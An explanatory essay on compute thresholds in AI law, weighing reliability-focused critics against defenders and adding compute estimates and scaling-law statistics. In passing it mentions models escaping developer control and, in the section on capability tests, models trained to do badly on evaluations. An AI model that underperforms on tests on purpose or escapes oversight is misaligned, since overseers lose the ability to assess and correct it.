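# The Reliability Case Against Compute Thresholds in AI Law

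## Compute thresholds, use triggers and the critics

A compute threshold is a rule in AI law that places duties on a developer once training a model takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act contains one, as do statutes in California, New York and Illinois. Legislators chose this measure because the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, have generally taken the most computing power to train, and because a developer can count operations before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

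Compute thresholds have several kinds of critics. Some think the main danger of AI comes from faulty systems that people trust too much, such as a fraud detector that accuses honest benefit claimants or a hospital tool that misses sick patients. These critics care about reliability, which is how consistently a system performs correctly in the conditions where people use it, rather than capability, which is what a model can do at its best or on average. Many of the systems they worry about are tiny by current standards, so a law that depends only on training compute does not cover them.

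### Triggers and duties

A trigger is the test that determines whether a law applies to a model, system or company. Duties are what the law then requires. People arguing about compute thresholds often confuse the two, for example by treating a complaint about the cost of an audit as a complaint about the 10^26 threshold.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend using a compute threshold as an "initial filter" to pick out the models a regulator should examine. The regulator's duties for the developer would then depend on that examination, which includes tests of what the model can do. They concede that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They also hold that in a full body of AI law, most requirements should not depend on training compute.

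California legislators have recently adjusted the trigger and the duties separately. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that later state bills moved away from liability and towards transparency. California's next bill, SB 53, kept the 10^26 threshold but mainly required disclosure. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators narrowed the trigger as the bill moved through the legislature, dropping models below the compute threshold and raising the revenue threshold for the heavier tier of duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

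A trigger misses when it fails to cover a dangerous system and raises a false alarm when it covers a harmless one. California's legislature allowed for misses in the findings that open its statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It conceded that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need further legislation.

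Duties can have gaps too, and a better trigger does not close them. All three state laws concern catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious criminal conduct by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. Suppose an employer screens applicants with a model trained using 10^27 FLOP, and the model wrongly rejects thousands of them. The developer easily meets the trigger, but its catastrophic-risk duties do not cover the rejections. Lowering the threshold would therefore answer critics who object that a compute law covers too few systems, but not those who object that it covers too few kinds of harm.

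### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations that computers perform to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A chip's speed, which is easily confused with this total, is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of the Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 10,000 such chips about a year. In practice it would take longer, because chips run well below their rated speed during training.

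For language models there is a shortcut that requires no knowledge of the hardware:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or word fragments it learns from. The 6 is roughly the number of arithmetic operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how the parameter should change takes roughly twice as many, which adds 4. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this estimate, and it has been standard since.

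Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold and well under half of the American one. To pass 10^26 FLOP, Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens. A résumé-screening model with 100 million parameters and a billion training tokens would need about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, which is more than a hundred million times below 10^26 and too low for any plausible adjustment of a compute threshold to cover it.

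For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the shortcut should count those active parameters instead of the total. Leading developers often publish neither parameter nor token counts, so outsiders have to guess the compute from the chips and training time. Heim and Koessler reply that the companies renting out the computing power could verify a developer's total compute without disclosing proprietary details.

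Deciding which operations belong in the total is harder. Developers first train a model on a very large body of data (pre-training), then refine it with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the known regularities between compute and performance concern pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, and that downstream companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, which makes constant re-measurement impractical. But they also cite estimates that refinements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The 1% figure is also outdated, since developers now put far more compute into reinforcement learning than they did in 2024.

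A recital of the EU AI Act instead counts the compute for all activities meant to enhance a model before deployment, and the three state laws expressly include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Under the state definition, Meta could have brought Llama 3.1 405B over the threshold without a new pre-training run, but only by using about 1.6 times the original compute on refinements.

### The thresholds in law

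President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first national compute threshold. It required companies developing models above 10^26 operations to notify the government, report how they secured the model's weights (its trained parameters) and share the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models of DNA or RNA, as the policy writer Dean Ball noted in his 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

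| Measure | Compute threshold | Further tier | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26; 10^23 for DNA or RNA models | None | Revoked January 20, 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25, which creates a presumption of systemic risk | None based on revenue | Rules on models enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| California SB 53 (September 2025) | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | In effect since January 1, 2026 |
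| New York RAISE Act (December 2025, amended March 2026) | 10^26 | Same | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (July 2026) | 10^26 | Same | Takes effect January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

The tenfold gap between the European and American state thresholds is smaller than it looks. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, and at that rate the largest training runs grow tenfold in about twenty months.

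The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable in August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). Since then the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The act as a whole will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. An amending package, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk uses. Raposo (2026), who thinks the act asks too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the package only gave Brussels more time. So in the EU the duties that depend on compute became enforceable well before most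 of the duties that depend on high-risk use.

The three state laws are close copies of one another. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and signed the final version in March 2026, according to Davis Polk, another law firm. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that one amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the $500 million revenue test, so the act now uses compute to determine which developers it covers and revenue to determine how much they must do. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Its law is the only one of the three that requires a yearly independent audit. Davis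 Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together are a de facto national standard, since developers of frontier models will operate in those states anyway. Congress could still undo that. A bipartisan House draft, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered in June, would override state AI laws for three years.

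None of the states treats 10^26 as permanent. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change the definitions, though only the legislature can change them. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute does well on all three, but these criteria only concern how easy the law is to administer, and a trigger could meet them all and still cover the wrong systems.

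A use trigger imposes duties based on what a system is used for, such as hiring or medical care, regardless of its size. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 took this approach, setting duties for high-risk systems with a focus on algorithmic discrimination. Such a rule covers the 6 × 10^17 FLOP résumé screener as soon as an employer relies on it, but doesn't cover a far larger model until someone puts it to a listed use.

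### The reliability-focused critics

The writers most often grouped under this heading all worry about AI that does not work as advertised, but they have no common position on compute thresholds, and some have never published a view on them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have explicitly criticised the thresholds. Their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) is mostly about products that fail, especially software that claims to predict how individual people will behave. In a 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, they argue that whether a model is safe depends on the setting in which people use it, so nobody can judge its safety from the model alone. They cite the search for a compute threshold as one example of the mistake of trying to do so. They write that policymakers had no meaningful basis for choosing a number and converged on 10^26 rather arbitrarily.

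The AI Now Institute, a New York policy organisation, has also addressed compute thresholds, but its complaint is chiefly about which harms the law attends to. *Mind the Gap* (2024), by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, argues that a preoccupation with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons has narrowed policy to tools such as compute thresholds, while armed forces already use commercial models in surveillance and targeting, where errors kill civilians. AI Now also opposes regulating only how models are used. In a 2023 brief on the EU AI Act, it insisted that general-purpose models carry risks of their own and that regulators must oversee them throughout their development, because a rule confined to applications would let the original developer pass responsibility to its customers.

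Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, signed that brief but is hard to place on this question. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which she wrote with Emily Bender and others, treats scale itself as part of the problem because nobody can properly document such large training datasets and the models use a lot of energy. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), which she wrote with Émile Torres, argues that engineers cannot adequately test a system meant to do everything and should build systems with a defined scope instead. Someone could read either paper as a reason to regulate large models more strictly, but neither argues for or against a legal threshold.

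Deborah Raji, who studies how outsiders can audit AI, wrote *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) with Elizabeth Kumar, Aaron Horowitz and Andrew Selbst. The paper gathers cases of deployed systems that failed at their task, and criticizes policy debates for assuming that AI products work. It points to consumer protection and product safety law, among other tools, as ways to get evidence that a product works. The paper addresses a different question from compute thresholds and appeared before any government had adopted one, so anyone who cites it to show that Raji opposes them is inferring her view.

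Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has spent years cataloguing the errors of language models, urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, which had a compute trigger, but warned that the bill would not be nearly enough. In testimony to the US Senate in 2023, Marcus had called for a safety review, modeled on drug approval, before companies release an AI product to a hundred million people. The number of people a system reaches would trigger that review, rather than its training compute or its use in a listed field. Heim and Koessler see some merit in adding the number of users to a compute threshold, but point out that nobody knows that number before release.

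### Other opponents of thresholds

Two other groups object to compute thresholds without sharing the reliability critics' main worry. The first questions whether compute still tracks what a model can do. Its best-known member is Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher. Heim and Koessler summarise her 2024 paper as questioning training compute as a proxy for risk and warning that thresholds may soon be obsolete. They reply that the paper neglects the limited role of thresholds as a first filter. A better measure of capability could in principle answer this group's objection, but it would change little for the reliability critics, because even a perfect measure would still miss a weak system in a position of trust.

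Opponents of burdens on industry worry mostly about false alarms. Ball points out in Hyperdimensional that compute costs money, so developers try to use less of it even without a legal reason to do so. In Ball's view, this leaves regulators with two bad options. If they keep raising the threshold, they cover only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller ones reach the same capabilities unobserved. If they leave it at 10^26, falling prices will eventually bring much of the industry under government oversight. Ball would keep reporting requirements at the frontier and otherwise rely on existing law and voluntary technical standards.

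A reliability-focused critic would agree with much of this, including the call for standards of reliability. They disagree about the facts. Ball's case against broad oversight relies on what the essay calls a "lack of manifest harms from advanced AI systems so far", while the critics' case is that AI already causes widespread harm, through systems nobody would call advanced. Ball has also opposed state bills built on use triggers. Ball was noticeably warmer towards SB 53 than towards SB 1047, although both set the same compute figure, which suggests that Ball had objected more to SB 1047's duties than to its threshold. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally wary of regulation, is similarly receptive to a light version of such laws. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed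 rules can.

David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, has objected to state AI regulation in general. In October 2025 he accused the AI company Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and blamed it for a frenzy of state rules that hurt start-ups. Two months later Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which threatens lawsuits over what it calls "the most onerous and excessive" state AI laws. The order singles out Colorado's law as an example, which has a use trigger and no compute threshold.

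## The argument against compute thresholds and the replies

The reliability-focused critics have never published a joint statement of their case, and most of them discuss compute thresholds only in passing. Their separate points do fit together into one argument, though:

1. The harm that a faulty AI system does depends on how often it errs, how much is at stake in each decision, how many people it affects and how far people trust its output.
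2. Training compute fixes none of those four things.
3. A compute threshold therefore misses some harmful small systems and covers some harmless large ones.
4. AI law should deal first with the harm that faulty systems are doing to people now.
5. So a compute threshold is the wrong trigger for AI law.

The first three steps are about how AI causes harm, while the fourth is a judgement about what the law is for. Critics seldom state the fourth step, but their conclusion depends on it. A law isn't defective for missing harms it was never meant to address, just as a speed camera isn't defective for missing burglars. Most defenders of thresholds accept some version of the first three steps and reject the fourth.

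### What makes a faulty system harmful

The first step amounts to a rough formula:

expected harm = people affected × error rate × share of errors that people act on × harm per error

Suppose a benefits agency checks 100,000 claims with a small model that wrongly flags 4% of them as fraud, and caseworkers accept 90% of those flags without looking further. The agency will then cut off benefits to 3,600 honest people. A model with a thousand times the training compute and the same error rate could answer a million trivia questions and harm nobody, because a reader loses almost nothing from a wrong answer.

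*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Raji, Kumar and colleagues, offers the fullest support for this view. From a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, the researchers selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, and sorted them by cause. Some systems were built for impossible tasks, such as inferring from a face whether someone is a criminal. Some had engineering faults, including corrupt data and no working way to appeal. Others failed only after release, in conditions their designers had not tested. In the remaining cases, the seller had overstated what the product could do.

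The collection can't show how common failure is, because a database of controversies leaves out the systems that worked. It does help test the claim about compute, since one can ask how many of these failures a larger training run would have prevented. More compute cannot make it possible to identify criminals from their faces, and it doesn't create an appeals process or make a salesperson honest. It may well help systems handle conditions they weren't tested in. Raji and colleagues describe a language model in Google's search engine that could not handle negation, so someone who asked what to do during a seizure got a list of things not to do. Larger models make that kind of mistake less often.

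The formula also covers only harm from errors, so it omits the harm done when a model gives someone useful help in building a weapon. In 2022, Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control of a highly intelligent system "extremely premature" and remarked that AI has to work at all before it can work too well. AI systems have become far more capable since then. But the case against faulty products doesn't depend on that remark, because benefit systems can go on failing while other models become dangerously capable.

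Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property*, from the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, supports the reliability critics less than its title suggests, because it is mainly about misuse. For example, a phishing email, which tries to trick its reader into opening a malicious link, can look exactly like an honest reminder about a deadline. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which isn't part of the model's input, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same reasoning applies to many accidents and cases of bias, "though less strongly". But they set aside people's overreliance on flawed models for legal or medical advice, which is close to the reliability critics' central worry, and say that studying the model does make sense for this kind of harm.

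Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow exceptions, so they differ from O'Keefe mainly in emphasis.

### What training compute can indicate

A model's training compute doesn't determine the stakes of using it. In *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (2025), Dinah van der Geest of the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 imagines a government that screens asylum applications with a relatively small language model. A mistake could deny someone protection or keep a family apart, and the applicant might never learn why. The danger comes from the decision the government has handed to the model and from the lack of human oversight. The example is hypothetical, but van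 der Geest pairs it with a real case, the simple risk-profiling algorithm that Dutch tax officials used against benefit claimants.

*Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) compares AI systems to cars. A Ford F-150 pickup is much bigger and more powerful than a small Fiat, but careful drivers taking F-150s through town at 10 miles an hour are less dangerous than inexperienced teenagers driving Fiats at 90. Both kinds of driver must obey the same speed limits, and Frazier and Reddie conclude that AI law should likewise look at how people use a system. The analogy supports regulating use, but road law also takes account of the vehicle, and anyone driving a forty-tonne lorry needs a special licence however carefully they drive. A defender of compute thresholds could argue that frontier models are like these lorries and need special rules however carefully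 people use them.

The number of people affected is less closely tied to compute. Heim and Koessler expect more capable models to attract more users, and a developer who has spent tens of millions of dollars on training needs customers. But a public agency can apply a tiny system to everyone in a programme, because the people it assesses have no choice. Michigan falsely accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment fraud using such a system.

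Error rates and trust are harder to link to compute. Frazier and Reddie argue that errors depend largely on how well a model's training data fits the place where people use it. A model trained mostly on English-language medical literature and data from North American hospitals may do badly with records from rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa, and later fine-tuning can only partly fix this. They therefore want regulators to look at training data instead of compute. But the largest training runs also tend to use the broadest data, so compute may partly indicate fit.

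Heim and Koessler point out in a footnote that more capable models tend to be more accurate and robust, which reduces harm, but that people also rely on them more, which increases it. They say that nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger. Suppose a new model errs in 2% of cases where its predecessor erred in 4%, but users now act on 90% of its errors instead of 30%. In every thousand cases, users would act on 18 errors instead of 12, a 50% increase even though the new model makes half as many errors.

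The critics are right that compute determines none of the four factors, but a proxy only has to correlate roughly with what regulators care about. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with a model's loss (its error in predicting text), loss with capability, and capability with risk, and they say that no link is perfect. If each correlation were 0.8 and nothing else connected the four quantities, compute and risk would correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. That might still be enough to sort general-purpose models by their potential for large-scale harm. Compute is of little use for judging the asylum screener, because most of the risk there comes from the government's choice to use it.

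### Hooker's case against the numbers

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argues mainly that compute is a poor and worsening guide even to capability. Small models keep overtaking much larger ones as developers find better data and training methods. Scaling laws, which relate compute to performance, have been reliable only for predicting loss. Legislators need to know when a model will become able to do something dangerous, but predictions of specific abilities are often wrong. Many published scaling laws are also based on fewer than a hundred models. Hooker therefore thinks the science is too weak to justify an exact threshold.

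Hooker adds that no government had explained its choice of number. Larger models produce more toxic text and memorise more of their training data, which can expose private information, but both problems appear far below 10^25. Hooker also found loopholes. For example, a developer could avoid the executive order's lower threshold for biological models by keeping the biological share of the training data below half.

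The numbers are less arbitrary than this suggests. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer that accompanies Hooker's paper, quotes the European Commission's explanation that the capabilities of models above its threshold are "not yet well enough understood". According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article that defends thresholds, 10^26 was roughly five times the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. Governments set both numbers near the limit of what anyone had experience with at the time. That is a reason to look closely at models above the thresholds, though it doesn't show that danger begins there. It also implies that the thresholds should move as experience grows.

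In July 2024, Hooker observed that no model then in use met the executive order's threshold of 10^26 and that the EU's would affect only a handful. Hooker concluded that governments were concentrating on future models when those already in use posed considerable risks. The point about future models is out of date. Heim and Koessler report that training compute grows fourfold a year, and at that rate developers close a fivefold gap in about fourteen months. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected ten notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 81 models above 10^26 and 165 above the EU's 10^25 by the end of 2028. An exact count isn't possible, and Epoch AI has had to infer the compute of some models from their benchmark scores.

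A threshold of 10^26 now covers models that exist. As their number grows, regulators with few technical staff may have more models to examine than they can manage. The reliability critics' objection still holds, because an asylum screener or fraud detector of modest size remains as far below the threshold as it was in 2024.

Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts itself. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5% to 10%. The EU similarly defines the risk of poverty as an income below 60% of the median instead of a fixed sum. Regulators would always have a predictable number of models to examine, including some already in use, which Hooker says would ensure that "current harms are not neglected". Whether it would do so depends on the index. If regulators ranked models by benchmark scores, the asylum screener would come near the bottom.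 Developers would also struggle to predict before training whether a model would land in the top 10%, so the proposal does badly on one of California's criteria.

### Newsom's veto

Governor Newsom made the argument most prominently when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to shut down models under their control. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom wrote that a law confined to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, without considering whether the system was used in a high-risk environment, for critical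 decisions or with sensitive data.

These are the misses and false alarms described in the third step of the critics' argument. Some of Newsom's reasons differed from theirs. His warning that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" referred to the catastrophic dangers that SB 1047 addressed. He also worried about curtailing innovation, and he agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold and whose requirements depend no more on where people use a model than SB 1047's did. If the threshold had been his main objection, he would have had to veto SB 53 too.

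The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that rules about use come too late, because once a developer has built a dangerous system without precautions, a government can restrict its use but has no way to enforce the restrictions. This is a serious objection when criminals can download the model or when it escapes its developer's control. The objection is much weaker against rules for hiring or asylum, where the user is an employer or a public agency that a court can easily find.

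### The first-filter reply

Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold is only an initial filter. They argue that the cruder the measure, the lighter and more provisional the duties it directly triggers should be, and regulators would lift any precautions that proved unnecessary. They compare the filter with American environmental regulation, in which a contaminant concentration above a set level leads to a fuller risk assessment. They also cite the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This second precedent also supports the critics, because the number of users is one of their own four factors.

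The practical case for using compute as the filter is strong. Developers already have to estimate the total in advance to budget for chips. Evading the threshold is difficult because, with a given method, less compute generally produces a less capable model. Cost also tracks compute closely, so a high threshold spares start-ups and university researchers. On Heim and Koessler's optimistic 2024 assumptions about chip rental, a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million.

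Testing every model for dangerous abilities would be more direct, but *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* lists several problems with using such tests to decide which models the law covers. Testing can only happen once the model exists. There is no agreed standard for the tests, so two evaluators may disagree about whether the law applies. It is far easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from the month after Newsom's veto, adds that testing everything would ruin many start-ups and waste thousands of evaluations on models that plainly lack dangerous abilities.

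These are all advantages over capability tests. Compute has less of an advantage over a use trigger, because an employer also knows in advance that it is about to screen job applicants with software, and an inspector can check this. A use trigger is harder to apply to the original developer, who cannot foresee everything customers will do with a general-purpose model.

The filter also deals with only one of the two kinds of error the critics describe, because later tests can correct its false alarms but not its misses. Suppose a year brings a thousand new models, ten of them dangerous, and the threshold covers forty models, including eight of the dangerous ones. Regulators test forty models instead of a thousand. The developers of the 32 harmless models go through a round of tests, and then the regulators leave them alone. The other two dangerous models are never tested, so they go undetected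 however good the tests are.

How much harm false alarms do depends on the duties that the threshold triggers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds by arguing that if they only require developers to register their models, the worst outcome is that some companies do more paperwork than intended. It accepts that rules restricting how companies deploy models would need careful cost-benefit analysis. The EU already requires more than registration. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure their models against theft.

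Defenders have two answers to the cases that thresholds miss. The first is to give regulators discretion, as in the EU, where the European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the line. Discretion would help with an unusually efficient small model, and with a model whose performance a company raises by using more compute on each answer, a practice that *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes as a threat to the whole approach. It would not help with a weak model in a position of trust. The second answer is that thresholds were never the right tool for such cases.

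### Harms that thresholds were never meant to cover

Heim and Koessler write that people create the risk of bias and discrimination when they apply models in education, hiring and public services, and that the law should address it in those uses as well as in the model. They also exclude two other areas from the role of compute thresholds. One is copyright and privacy, where the rules should cover every general-purpose model, and the other is liability after the fact under tort or criminal law. Transformer likewise calls compute thresholds "poorly suited" to racial bias and non-consensual sexual imagery. It says they exist for "anticipated" risks, meaning abilities that no model has yet but that the next generation might, such as substantial help with a biological weapon. Developers have generally reached new abilities first with their largest models, so it is sensible to check those models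 for them.

This reply rejects the fourth step of the critics' argument, that AI law should deal first with present harm from faulty systems. If a country can have one law for frontier models and another for automated decisions about people, the first can't be faulted for not protecting asylum seekers. An objector would have to show that the frontier law doesn't achieve its own purpose, as Hooker tries to do.

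Several of the critics already partly accept this position. Van der Geest would keep training compute as one input among many, alongside capability tests and assessments of a system's effect on people. Frazier and Reddie allow that crossing a compute threshold could prompt closer scrutiny of a model's training data and intended uses. Cohere concedes that thresholds are not "entirely without merit". These critics all oppose using compute as the main or only test, as do Heim and Koessler.

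### The displacement rejoinder

Critics reply that the dispute matters even if both camps want both kinds of rule, because legislatures pass one AI bill instead of a full body of law, and they move on after the long fight to pass it. A law about large models can then take the place of one about present harm, even though nobody argued that it should.

Critics have made this complaint since before any compute threshold was in force. After the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, an opinion piece from AlgoSoc (2023), a Dutch research programme, called the focus on frontier models a mistake that looked increasingly like "safety washing". Frazier and Reddie warn that treating compute as the main test could divert attention and resources from better indicators of harm. Van der Geest links thresholds to "doomer" narratives that put speculative catastrophes ahead of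 the harm AI does today.

The critics who make this argument have different scarce resources in mind. Legislators have limited time and political capital. Hooker is concerned that regulators are short of technical staff. Cohere worries that safety teams inside companies may have to neglect bias and misinformation while they meet requirements about hypothetical dangers. A law could use up one of these resources without affecting the others. For example, a disclosure rule for a dozen large developers needs very few inspectors, but it may still be the only AI bill a legislature takes up that year. Newsom's phrase about a false sense of security suggests another concern, that voters who hear the state has regulated AI could stop asking for more.

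For displacement to count against compute thresholds, the lost law also has to have been a real possibility. If a bill on automated hiring would have failed anyway, the frontier law displaced nothing. A frontier law could even help with the regulation of smaller models, because regulators who learn to examine large models gain staff and skills that they can use on small ones. Hooker makes a similar point in favour of giving new safety institutes a predictable number of models to study. Newsom wrote in the veto message that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the preceding thirty days, so California, at least, was able to handle several AI bills at once. A legislature that used its one slot on hiring software would also leave frontier models without a law. The record of states that have tried both kinds of trigger is better evidence of displacement than either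 side's intuition.

### Facts and priorities

Evidence could settle several of these disputes. Researchers can measure whether training compute still tracks capability and whether small models now match much larger ones at dangerous tasks. They could also study whether people's growing trust in better models outweighs the drop in errors, a question Heim and Koessler leave open. Displacement is also a factual question, but a difficult one because the answer depends on which laws would otherwise have passed.

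Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed about the facts. Suppose everyone accepted that frontier models carry a 1% chance each year of a disaster that harms 100,000 people, and that faulty small systems are certain to harm 1,000 people a year. The expected number of victims is the same, but some people would still give priority to the disaster because a society may not recover from it. Others would put the certain victims first, perhaps because they are disproportionately poor or belong to minorities and have waited longest for protection. In practice the two sides also disagree about the facts, including how likely such a disaster is. Cohere calls the risks behind thresholds "hypothetical and un-evidenced", while Transformer expects dangerous abilities to arrive with the next generations of models.

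Whether to exempt small developers also depends on priorities. Heim and Koessler list the exemption of start-ups as an advantage of thresholds. Someone worried about the asylum screener may disagree, because a start-up could have built it.

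## Statistical evidence on training compute and capability

Heim and Koessler's defence of thresholds depends on rough correlations between training compute and loss, loss and capability, and capability and risk. Researchers can test the first two with data on language models. Compute and capability are closely related across models that range from tiny to enormous, but much less closely among models of similar size. Developers have also found several ways to make a model more capable without a larger training run.

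### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that predicts a model's performance from the resources that went into training it. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published influential ones in 2020, in the paper that used the 6 × parameters × tokens shortcut. They trained language models of many sizes and found that loss fell smoothly as compute grew:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

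Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of roughly 11%. The formula applies only if the training method stays the same. A developer who finds better data or a better design gets a lower loss from the same compute than the formula predicts.

Loss measures only how well a model predicts text. To measure what a model can do, researchers use benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks. Scores usually follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows, flat near the level of random guessing, steep in the middle and flat again near 100%. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) describes the lower part of such a curve for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Below 10^24 FLOP, most models did little better than chance. Above that, scores rose by about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute.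 On a set of hard mathematics problems, the gain was 17 points, with much more scatter.

A single benchmark cannot distinguish the best models once they all score near the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability. The resulting capability estimates rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. This is good evidence for the relation because the method used no information about compute.

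Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a simple comparison can overstate the effect of compute. Ho and colleagues therefore also compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, where the models shared the same data and methods. On average, ten times the compute added about 0.39 units of capability. On the same scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart.

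### How much compute explains

The largest study of the question is by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and compared their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their regression splits each score into four parts:

log-odds of the score = β × log10(compute) + release period + developer + whatever is left over for the individual model

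The estimated β of 0.79 means that ten times the training compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, so a model that scored 50% would be expected to score 69%.

Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, while 47% came from differences between individual models that were not explained by compute, release period or developer. For comparison, two quantities that correlate at 0.8 share 64% of their variation.

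The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, that compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier. That figure comes from a different calculation, in which Mertens and colleagues worked out how much of the top-scoring models' predicted performance came from compute. The share was 77% for Llama 2 70B, the top model of the earliest period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the top model of the latest. Training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the two, so compute's large share is unsurprising. The calculation helps explain why the best model of 2025 beat the best model of 2023, but it doesn't measure how well compute ranks the leading models of a given year.

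In the regressions on major developers, ten times the compute tripled the odds of a correct answer among the 61 smaller models but multiplied them by only 1.6 among the 61 larger ones. Compute was therefore a weaker guide among the larger models, which are closest to a legal threshold.

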